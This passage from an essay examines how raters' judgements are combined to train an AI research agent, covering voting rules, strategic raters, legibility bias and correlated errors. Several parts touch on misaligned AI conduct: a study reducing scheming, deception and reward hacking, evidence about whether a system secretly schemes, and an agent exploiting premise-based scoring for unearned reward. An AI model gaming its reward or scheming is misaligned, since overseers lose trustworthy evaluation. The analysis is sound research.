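In the 5/3/2 pool, suppose each of the four original papers starts with a weight of one quarter, and the benchmark experiment then splits its quarter equally with its copy. If a paper counts as tying with itself, the benchmark experiment's weighted win rate is about 0.64 and the mixed paper's is 0.625. Without the weights they would be 0.66 and 0.60, so reweighting removes most but not all of the benchmark experiment's lead. Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee assumes that raters are nearly evenly split between near-copies, but these ten raters all prefer the original. With an even split,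 the mixed paper would win, as it did before anyone added the copy.

Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. A measure based on wording might group together all papers full of definitions and proofs, and the theorists would then get less weight because they share a style.

### Majority labels and simple reward models

Some developers replace the raters' split on each pair with a single label for the option the majority preferred. This discards disagreement as if it were noise. Halpern and colleagues note that it also changes the reward model's voting rule to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

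Switching to majority labels matters most when one school has a narrow majority. With six empirical raters, one interpretability researcher and three theorists, the mixed paper has the highest Borda count, 20 to the benchmark experiment's 19. Under majority labels, the benchmark experiment wins all three of its comparisons. The six empirical raters determine every label, so the reward model would be the same without the other four's ratings.

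The reward model's limited flexibility causes a different failure. The proof assumed that the model could give each paper any score, but a real model computes scores from features of the text, so adjusting one paper's score shifts the scores of others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results can reverse a preference that every rater shares.

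This version of their construction has ten raters and two features, the amount of experiment and the amount of theory. Each of three papers, P, Q and R, has a near-twin with slightly less experiment, and R's twin also has slightly more theory. Six raters like both features, but like theory three times as much as experiment. The other four dislike experiment and don't care about theory.

| Paper | Experiment | Theory | Value to the six | Value to the four | Fitted score |
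|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 6 | −3 | 0.75 |
| P's twin | 2.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −2.9 | 0.73 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| Q's twin | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | **0.22** |
| R's twin | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.9 | **0.20** |

All ten raters prefer R's twin to R, the six because it has more theory and the four because it has less experiment. But if every rater always picks the paper they value more, the best-fitting weights are about 0.22 on experiment and 0.09 on theory, which rank R above its twin. Most comparisons are between papers that differ much more than twins do, and the weights that best fit those comparisons rank this pair incorrectly.

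Ge and colleagues show that a broad family of training losses can fail in this way, and that using majority labels does not help. They propose instead ranking by Copeland's rule, with the added requirement that the ranking respect every unanimous preference. The error in the example is small, and a neural network is far more flexible than the example's two-weight model. But agreement across rival schools is probably rare and valuable, so losing it when fitting the reward model would be unfortunate.

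### Raters who misreport

Raters can sometimes gain by rating dishonestly. In the original pool, the benchmark experiment loses to the mixed paper by 18 points to 20. Suppose two of the five empirical raters pretend that the mixed paper is the worst of the four papers and the theorem the second best. The mixed paper drops to 16 points, the theorem rises to 10, and the benchmark experiment wins with 18. If all ten raters moved the mixed paper to the bottom of their lists, the only paper that everybody found acceptable would finish last with no points.

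*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand the rule that combines their ratings. Alignment researchers are more likely than most raters to understand that rule, and many of them care a great deal about which research gets done. No study has shown them giving false ratings, and a rater who sees only a few pairs may not know which false ratings would help.

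Averaging numerical scores has the same weakness. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3 but expects two others to each give it a 6. An honest 3 produces an average of 5, while a dishonest 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what the rater wants. The median is 6 either way, so the rater gains nothing by lying if scores are combined that way.

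Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend this idea to whole reward models. They fit a separate model to each rater, take the median of each feature's weight across raters, and allow for the uncertainty in each estimate. Under fairly strong assumptions, raters then gain little by lying. They also prove that, without such assumptions, any method under which raters never gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average value, where k is the number of raters.

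Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that drawing one rater at random and following that rater's preferences gives complete protection against misreporting. A rater's report matters only if the draw picks that rater, and in that case reporting truthfully serves them best. They prove the same for a method that holds a separate vote on each choice the system faces, provided that extra votes for an option never count against it. In the original pool, drawing a rater at random produces the benchmark experiment 50% of the time, the circuit study 30% and the theorem 20%. It never produces the mixed paper, and its choices have an average Borda count of 15, compared with the mixed paper's 20.

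### Rules a developer could choose instead

No rule avoids every problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options solely by how people compare those two, then it copies one person's ranking. The Borda count gives up the last of these conditions, which is why adding near-copies of an option can change its result. The choice of rule can decide the outcome, as in a set of 23 ballots from Conitzer and colleagues on which three respectable voting rules pick three different winners.

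One alternative is maximin, which scores each option by how well it does with the group that likes it least, then picks the option with the highest score. Measured by rank, the mixed paper wins in all three pools, since every rater puts it second and each of the other papers comes third or last with at least one school. Maximin fully protects small schools, perhaps too much, since a school with one member counts as much as a school with nine. The result can therefore depend on which groups are recognized as schools. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a version of maximin designed for training language models also rewards misreporting.

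Nash welfare is less extreme. It multiplies the raters' values instead of adding them, so one very low value greatly lowers an option's score. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but for two people, one from each half, the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the option everyone likes moderately. Unlike maximin, it takes into account how many raters hold each view. If a rater's first to fourth choices are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, the benchmark experiment narrowly wins the 7/2/1 pool, while the mixed paper wins the 2/1/7 pool, where the Borda count chose the theorem. But a developer can't calculate Nash welfare from a single comparison per rater.

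Maximal lotteries need only the comparisons. They are useful when the majority's preferences go round in a circle, as in this invented pool of ten raters with new rankings:

- Four prefer benchmark, then circuit, then theorem.
- Three prefer circuit, then theorem, then benchmark.
- Three prefer theorem, then benchmark, then circuit.

The benchmark experiment beats the circuit study 7 to 3, the circuit study beats the theorem 7 to 3, and the theorem beats the benchmark experiment 6 to 4. A single score for each paper can't represent this cycle. The Borda counts are 11, 10 and 9, so a pooled reward ranks the benchmark experiment first even though six of the ten raters prefer the theorem to it.

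A maximal lottery instead assigns each paper a probability so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. It is the best strategy in a game where two players each name a paper, and the player whose paper more raters prefer scores points equal to the margin. In rock-paper-scissors, the equivalent strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Here the maximal lottery gives the benchmark experiment a probability of 0.4, the circuit study 0.2 and the theorem 0.4.

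The lottery's average margin is zero against each of the three options. Against an opponent who always names the benchmark experiment, it loses by 4 votes when it draws the circuit study and wins by 2 when it draws the theorem, for an average of 0.2 × (−4) + 0.4 × 2 = 0. Against the circuit study the average is 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × (−4) = 0, and against the theorem it is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.2 × 4 = 0.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. The developer trains a model to predict which of two papers raters would prefer, without scoring either one separately. The agent then plays the game against versions of itself, with the usual drift penalty, until there is no other way of writing papers that raters would prefer to its own.

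But a maximal lottery does not protect minorities. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it, so in the 7/2/1 pool the agent would write only benchmark experiments. Adding exact copies of an option does not affect the lottery, but adding near-copies can.

The table compares the rules on the three original pools.

| Rule | 5 / 3 / 2 | 7 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
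| Borda count (pooled reward) | Mixed | Benchmark | Theorem |
| Copeland (majority labels) | Mixed | Benchmark | Theorem |
| Maximin, by rank | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Nash welfare, values 4 to 1 | Mixed | Benchmark | Mixed |
| Maximal lottery | Benchmark, mixed or any blend of them | Benchmark | Theorem |
| Random rater | Benchmark 50%, circuit 30%, theorem 20% | Benchmark 70%, circuit 20%, theorem 10% | Benchmark 20%, circuit 10%, theorem 70% |

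### How much value a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare pooled rewards with Nash learning by their distortion. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that people might get only a quarter of the value that was possible.

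In this model of raters, each rater values every option between 0 and 1, and prefers A to B with probability σ(s × (value of A − value of B)). The number s measures how reliably raters choose what they value more. When s is 5, a rater who values one paper at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

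The lowest distortion any voting rule can guarantee is about 2.5 when s is 5 and close to s/2 for larger values, and maximal lotteries achieve it. The Borda count's distortion is at least about s when s is large, which is twice that minimum, and Gölz and colleagues could prove only that it grows no faster than s². The gap widens once the developer limits how far the agent can move from its starting model. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, while the distortion of an ordinary pooled reward can grow exponentially with s, or be unbounded if the developer samples the pairs in certain ways.

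The guarantees get worse as raters become more reliable, because a rater's hesitation between two papers shows that they are close in value. Without that hesitation, the ratings show only the order.

These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in ordinary populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, distortion averaged only 1.28 even for the worst-served group. A method that could give different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08. It achieves the same worst-case limit for every group that the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. A research agent using this method would write different papers for different schools, which is possible only if the schools don't have to share one research programme.

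Nobody has measured distortion for ratings of alignment research. On current evidence, Nash learning has the better guarantees, but a developer worried about small schools has more to gain from maximin, Nash welfare, or scores that require approval from people who usually disagree.

### Who belongs in the pool

All these rules start from an already chosen pool of raters. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample of the people an AI system will affect, or letting those people elect or appoint others to rate for them. Both methods need a list of who counts. For alignment research, that could be everyone who has published in the field, everyone a safety team would hire, or everyone the resulting AI systems will affect. The share of theorists would differ between these lists.

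Quality checks on raters can also change the mix of views in the pool. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons. OpenAI wanted the raters to stand in for its researchers, and it tended to reject candidates who agreed with those researchers less than 75% of the time. At a company with mostly empirical staff, the same test would remove many theorists before any votes were counted.

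Screening raters can change the majority verdict even when the check ignores their opinions. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

If the two theorists leave the original example pool, the remaining eight raters all rank the theorem last, and it has no chance of winning under any rule in the table.

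## Do ratings favour empirical alignment work?

Theorists can lose influence over a research agent even if they stay in the rater pool and nobody is prejudiced against them, because their work is harder to judge. Legibility is how easily a rater can see whether a piece of research succeeded. An experiment that cuts a model's rate of deception from 30% to 10% is highly legible, but a new definition of agency is much less so, because its value may depend on what other researchers do with it years later.

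Legible work can be bad, since raters can also see at once that a bad experiment failed. It can also be hard to automate, since experts might immediately recognise that an experiment is clever even if no agent would have thought of it. Work that is hard to assess can be easy to automate, since an agent can take minutes to produce pages of plausible theory that experts struggle to judge.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, uses "legible" differently, to describe a problem that company leaders and policymakers can recognise is unsolved. A company's leaders may understand that its model could deceive people, while raters can't tell whether a proposed safeguard against deception works.

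### Dai's argument about legible problems

Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem. Solving such a problem removes an obstacle to deployment, so the system arrives sooner and researchers have less time for illegible problems, which leaders can't see. Work on legible problems therefore has low or even negative value for preventing a catastrophe, and making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. If Dai is right, a research agent that specialises in legible problems could do harm even if all its papers are correct.

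Several commenters doubt that leaders would wait. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. Dai answers a similar objection by restricting the argument to problems that would delay deployment. This keeps the argument valid but narrows it considerably, because work on any other legible problem would not bring deployment forward. Another commenter gives the example of Anthropic's written specification of how its models should behave. Careful work would improve it, but a poor specification would be very unlikely to slow the company down.

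Work on legible problems may also help solve illegible ones. Dai attributes this view to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks aligning current models could build the knowledge needed to align more capable ones. Another commenter is more pessimistic than Dai and thinks progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The commenter's main example is training on human feedback.

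### How disagreement pulls scores towards the average

A statistical effect can push an agent towards legible work even if every rater is fair. Suppose the average paper has a quality of 0. The reliability of a rating is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences in quality, with the rest coming from raters' errors. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, give the best estimate of quality from one noisy rating, which amounts to

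expected quality = average + reliability × (rating − average)

The less reliable a rating is, the more the estimate of a paper's quality shrinks towards the average. For example, a theory paper might have a true quality of +2 and an empirical paper +1.5. Raters get both right on average, but their reliability is 0.4 for theory and 0.8 for empirical work. The theory paper's expected score is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the empirical paper's is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the better paper scores lower. A reward model trained on few ratings tends to make a similar adjustment, because its scores stay close to the average where the ratings provide little information.

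If an agent starts out writing the two papers equally often and the drift penalty β is 0.1, training on the ratings leads it to write the empirical paper 98% of the time. If it were trained on true quality, it would write the theory paper 99% of the time. The ratings also give the agent less incentive to get better at theory, since each point of real improvement raises its reward by 0.4 in theory and 0.8 in empirical work.

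The developer can fix this by averaging more ratings. With four independent raters per paper, reliability rises to about 0.73 for theory and 0.94 for empirical work, and the theory paper moves ahead, 1.45 to 1.41.

More ratings may not help if raters only compare papers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds that a rater picks the better paper as the true gap in quality multiplied by the rater's attention, plus any default preference. If the gap is 2 and attention is 0.2, raters with no default preference pick the better paper 60% of the time. They would do the same with full attention and a gap of 0.4. Xing describes the first choice as hard because hidden and the second as hard because close. A Bradley–Terry reward model treats both as close, so when the true gap is 2, further comparisons only make its wrong estimate of 0.4 more precise.

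Xing also gives an example in which the majority is right about every pair but the reward model still gets the ranking wrong. With invented papers in place of Xing's abstract items, suppose a theorem is better than a good experiment, which is better than a poor one. Raters prefer the theorem to each experiment 60% of the time, but they easily tell the experiments apart, preferring the good one 88% of the time. The theorem's win rates add up to 1.20 and the good experiment's to 1.28. A pooled reward ranks papers by these totals, as the Borda count does, so it puts the good experiment first.

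But real reward models don't always shrink disputed scores. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that standard reward models for chatbots were about as decisive on pairs people disagreed about as on pairs they agreed about. Without shrinkage, noise can favour theory. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both kinds of work, about 10% of theory papers in the example would get a raw rating above +2, compared with 4% of empirical papers. A developer who kept only the highest-rated papers would then keep too much theory.

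### Whether raters agree less about theory

The reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 are invented. The theory paper loses its lead only if reliability for theory is less than three quarters of reliability for empirical work, and evidence from grant review gives little reason to expect a gap that large. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports single-rater reliabilities of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, 0.19 for the sciences and about 0.23 for medical research, although another study put the figure at 0.80. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested many possible influences on disagreement, including research area, and found that most had small effects. But these studies compare whole disciplines, and theory and experiment within one field could differ more.

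Human reviewers don't always rate theory lower, either. At the ICLR conference in 2024, they accepted 50% of papers on learning theory, compared with about 31% of all papers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, had the AI model GPT-4o mini compare pairs of the same submissions and ranked them with the Bradley–Terry formula. Only 12% of the learning theory papers ranked high enough to be accepted. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned a preference for practical work from its training data, or may have been unable to follow the mathematics. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model and current ones are far better at mathematics, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, a developer who replaces experts with a cheap AI grader should check whether it can judge theory.

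### Anthropic's study of measurable failures

Developers can avoid raters by choosing problems that come with a numerical score. Chen and colleagues did this at Anthropic in August 2026 with ten known failures of AI models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. They chose these partly because public benchmarks already existed and a shortage of researchers' time was holding back progress. They also thought the work was comparatively safe to automate, because success depended on an objective test instead of fallible human judgement.

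For each failure, five agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results. A method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. Chen and colleagues then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations to provoke another into misbehaving. The top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for the audits also beat it in the audits in almost every case.

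For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

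This is strong evidence that agents can reduce failures that people already know how to measure. It can't show whether those failures matter most, because the same benchmarks scored both the humans and the agents, and a researcher who thought a benchmark measured the wrong thing could not score higher by saying so. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The study's checks also missed some side effects. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but every method passed because the test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance.

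frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants the field to build one large benchmark of safety research tasks with numerical scores, so that AI companies compete to top it. The post accepts that people would still have to choose the metrics, and that some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. frmsaul hopes that automating the measurable tasks would free researchers for these questions. But a popular leaderboard could also draw money and attention away from them.

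### Wentworth's streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that human researchers tend to choose problems they can easily make progress on, like a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, gets small but tangible results, and keeps his enthusiasm and funding. When this happens across a field, most of the people who remain are working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth thinks many researchers also turn away from a hard problem as soon as they see no way into it, and find a justification afterwards.

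Reinforcement learning would apply the same selection to a research agent with every batch of papers. But Wentworth assumes that most researchers are looking in the wrong place and tries only to explain why. Wentworth even allows that the easy problems could be the right ones. A critical reviewer of the post argues that much of this supposed streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of problems people can make progress on.

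### The case for preferring legible work

Work with clear feedback may get higher ratings because it is better. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* bases its case for experiments on the history of deep learning, and alignment might plausibly follow the same pattern. A researcher who learns within a week that an idea has failed can try another, while a theorist may build on a mistake for years. One of Dai's commenters adds that problems become easier to solve once researchers can demonstrate them in model organisms, so the legible problems may be the ones most worth working on at that point.

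Illegible work can also be empty without anyone noticing. Another commenter, who gave up income to work on such problems, asks how anyone could know which of these researchers are doing worthwhile work and which are wasting their time. Under the shrinkage formula, a theory paper with a true quality of −2 has an expected score of −0.8, which is better than the −1.2 of an empirical paper with a true quality of −1.5. An agent that could write only bad papers would therefore get its best scores by writing theory.

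Shrinkage is appropriate if the aim is to pick the best papers from a pile. In the example, the theory paper is truly worth +2, but a developer sees only ratings. Theory papers that a single rater scores at +2 have an average true quality of 0.8, so a developer who can choose only one paper is right to prefer an empirical paper rated +1.5. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, when fewer than half the candidates can be selected, the best selection takes a smaller share of the group that is harder to judge. The harm comes later, when an agent trained on such scores stops writing theory papers that better judgement might have shown to be excellent.

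### Corrections and their costs

A developer could score each paper only against others of its kind. In the example, the theory paper's expected rating is 1.26 standard deviations above the average for theory, and the empirical paper's is 1.34 above the average for empirical work, so the two papers score almost the same. But this treats the average theory paper as equal to the average empirical one, which is part of what the schools dispute. Someone also has to decide which kind a mixed paper belongs to.

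In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 50,289 ICLR papers and found that papers with the same score had different odds of acceptance depending on their topic. Among papers scored at about 5, the acceptance rate averaged 53% in the five most successful topics and 7% in the five least successful, though the typical gap between two topics in 2026 was only about 6 percentage points. Without an independent measure of quality, they can't tell whether reviewers underrate some topics or whether the people making the final decisions correct for it. They recommend that conferences report results separately for each topic.

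Another option is to report how reliable each score is and collect more ratings where reliability is low, but this would take a lot of experts' time. In Xing's model, raters who take in only a fifth of the difference between two papers need about 25 times as many comparisons to establish which is better. The money could be better spent on giving raters more time or help with checking proofs, which would increase the attention behind each comparison.

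Quotas would guarantee theory a fixed share of the agent's work. Emelianov and colleagues prove that selecting the same fraction of each group produces better choices on average than taking the highest raw ratings. Quotas may not help a developer who already allows for differences in reliability. When Zhang and colleagues made their AI ranking of ICLR papers match the mix of research areas that human reviewers had accepted, average citations per accepted paper fell from 20.00 to 18.97. That drop is modest, and citation counts favour large fields. Quotas also reward a kind of work even when none of it is good, a problem they share with guaranteed budgets for schools.

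### Measuring the bias directly

No published study appears to have measured this bias in ratings of alignment research. If raters from each school scored the same papers blind, a developer could compare how well they agree on theory and on empirical work. But raters can agree and still be wrong, so the developer would also need papers with known faults. Mahoney's accidental error in a psychology paper suggests a way to get them. The developer could plant mistakes of similar importance in proofs and in experiments, then count how many of each the raters find.

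## Are research ratings preferences or judgements of fact?

A rating can express a preference or a judgement of fact, and a pooled reward treats the two alike. A rater who scores the benchmark experiment above the theorem might mean "I want more work like this", and another rater can want something different without either being wrong. But the rater might instead mean "this result is valid and makes dangerous AI less likely", which is true or false whatever the raters think.

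Fairness between groups is a good reason to count everyone's preferences equally, but not to count false beliefs equally. If eight raters notice that an experiment's test data leaked into its training data and two miss it, the two votes don't make the experiment 20% sound, and ignoring them is not unfair to those raters.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for, supplying evidence about a fact, and deciding with authority on behalf of a wider population. A developer who wants evidence should pick the raters who know most, and can take agreement between them as a sign of quality. If the raters are instead deciding for a population, the developer should draw a representative sample of it and expect the sample's members to disagree as much as the population does.

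Alignment researchers are not a representative sample of the people AI will affect, so their schools have a weak claim to authority. A better reason to include raters from a small school is that they might notice errors others miss. If they do, they may deserve more influence than their numbers would give them.

### What a majority adds

Several fallible raters can judge a fact better than any one of them. The French mathematician Condorcet showed this in 1785 for votes between two answers. If voters all have the same chance of being right, above 50%, and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows.

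Suppose five raters decide whether an experiment is sound, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If 25 raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right 98% of the time. But if three raters on a panel of five share a school and always agree, they decide every vote, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

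A developer who counted the three as a single vote would have three independent votes and an accuracy of 78%. This would be unfair if the ratings were preferences, because each person's preference should count even when all three want the same thing. It makes sense if the ratings are judgements of fact, because the second and third copies of an opinion add no evidence. Conitzer and colleagues likewise suggest that AI developers might weight votes unequally when some raters have more experience or when some influence others.

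Raters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, concepts, methods and hypotheses among the common causes of voters' errors. For example, suppose all raters rely on a benchmark that is misleading for one paper in five. Each rater is right 80% of the time on ordinary papers and 30% of the time on papers where the benchmark misleads, or 70% overall. A majority vote among a huge pool of these raters would be right about nearly all the ordinary papers and wrong about nearly all the others, for an accuracy of 80%. A majority vote among just five independent raters, each also right 70% of the time, would be more accurate.

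Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds remain fallible but still do better than small groups.

### How many raters a pool is worth

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent raters a pool is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the raters always err together. The formula comes from the fact that averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, while averaging correlated errors divides it only by the effective number. Ten raters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent raters. A thousand would still be equivalent to slightly less than two, because the effective number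 cannot exceed 1/r.

The best measurements come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges' majority vote was right 72% of the time, against a predicted 94% for independent judges. Weighting the judges by accuracy and other standard ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of such shortfalls.

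Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were worth four to six independent ones. But those annotators were not members of rival schools judging a subject they had argued about for years. Nobody seems to have measured how correlated alignment researchers' judgements are.

Recruiting from several schools should help, though perhaps not by much. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 between AI judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, on a task of labelling products for online shops. If schools behaved like those families, ten raters from one school would be equivalent to 1.7 independent raters, the example pool of five, three and two to 2.2, and ten raters from ten different schools to 2.5. Kohli found an even smaller gap between families, so raters from different schools may still make the same errors.

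A more independent panel is also not always more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies, which were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. A developer therefore shouldn't add poor raters just because they make unusual mistakes.

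### Safety evidence that rests on one assumption

Papers can share errors, as raters can. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each giving some evidence that the next AI system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If we treat the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

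Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would bring the chance down to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, after reading all ten, we still see a 10% chance that their shared theory is false, in which case they provide no evidence and the chance of scheming remains 50%. The overall chance is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even though nobody made an error in any paper.

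Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to shared agents, human reviewers and methods. A rater pool from one school brings in all three sources, because its members share assumptions and their ratings train agents to share them too. The same people may then judge whether the resulting evidence is strong enough.

The formula for the effective number would not always reveal the problem, because it uses only correlations between pairs. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers in a group can depend on each other even when no two are correlated. The dependence can also appear suddenly, for instance when a new system learns to do something that many earlier papers assumed was impossible.

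### When majorities contradict each other

Even independent and competent raters can together produce a contradictory verdict if a paper raises several connected questions. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive its overseers, then find a method that appears to remove the deception. Three raters agree that their paper advances alignment only if the experiment is sound (p) and the small model resembles the real danger (q).

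| Rater | Sound experiment (p)? | Resembles the danger (q)? | Advances alignment (p and q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theory | Yes | No | No |
| Interpretability | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

The theorist doubts that a model trained to deceive resembles one that learned to deceive on its own. The interpretability researcher thinks the experiment should have included tests of the model's internals as well as its behaviour. Each rater is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox.

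List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the fault is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and its denial. They ask for a method of combining judgements that meets these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are rational.
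- **Anonymity:** swapping two people's opinions never changes the result.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on people's answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

No such method always gives the group a rational set of judgements. "Rational" here means that the group accepts either each claim or its denial, never both, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

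A developer has to give something up. It could drop anonymity by letting a research lead settle contradictions, but just giving raters different weights may not be enough. If the empirical rater has a weight of 40% and the others have 30% each, the majorities in the table stay the same. The developer could also leave some questions undecided, or hope that discussion brings the raters closer together.

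The raters don't have to agree completely for this last approach to work. List and Pettit show that majority verdicts are consistent if an odd number of raters can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Such an order might exist if the schools differed only in how much they trusted experiments. The raters in the table can't be lined up this way because they doubt different parts of the paper.

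### Scoring the premises or the conclusion

The remaining way out is to drop systematicity and treat some questions as more basic than others. A premise-based reward derives the conclusion from raters' majority answers on p and q, taken separately, so it rewards the paper in the table. A conclusion-based reward uses only their answers on whether the paper advances alignment, so it rejects the paper.

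Suppose five independent raters each have a 70% chance of being right about each premise. If both premises are true, premise-based scoring accepts the paper 70% of the time. Conclusion-based scoring accepts it only 48% of the time, because a rater has to be right about both premises to vote for it, which happens 49% of the time. Adding more raters would lower that acceptance rate further. But if one premise is false, premise-based scoring wrongly accepts the paper 14% of the time, compared with 7% for conclusion-based scoring.

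The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the better choice depends on what the raters are good at judging. Experts who can assess an experiment but can't reliably judge its overall value should rate the premises. Rating the premises also gives the agent more to learn from, since a low score on q shows that it needs a better model system rather than a better experiment.

However, an agent could exploit premise-based scoring. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each rejects a different one of three premises, so every premise gets two votes out of three, although nobody supports the purchase. An agent could similarly earn full reward for a paper that every school rejects, if each school rejects it for a different reason.

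This problem is less serious if the reward uses the share of votes for each premise instead of a yes-or-no majority. Multiplying the shares gives the paper in the table a reward of 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44, close to the 0.33 share of raters who think it advances alignment. A paper with three premises, each rejected by a different rater, would get 0.30, which is still too much when no rater thinks the paper advances alignment. A developer should probably also ask raters about the conclusion directly, and investigate any paper where that score differs widely from the one based on the premises.

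### Ratings that mix fact, importance and taste

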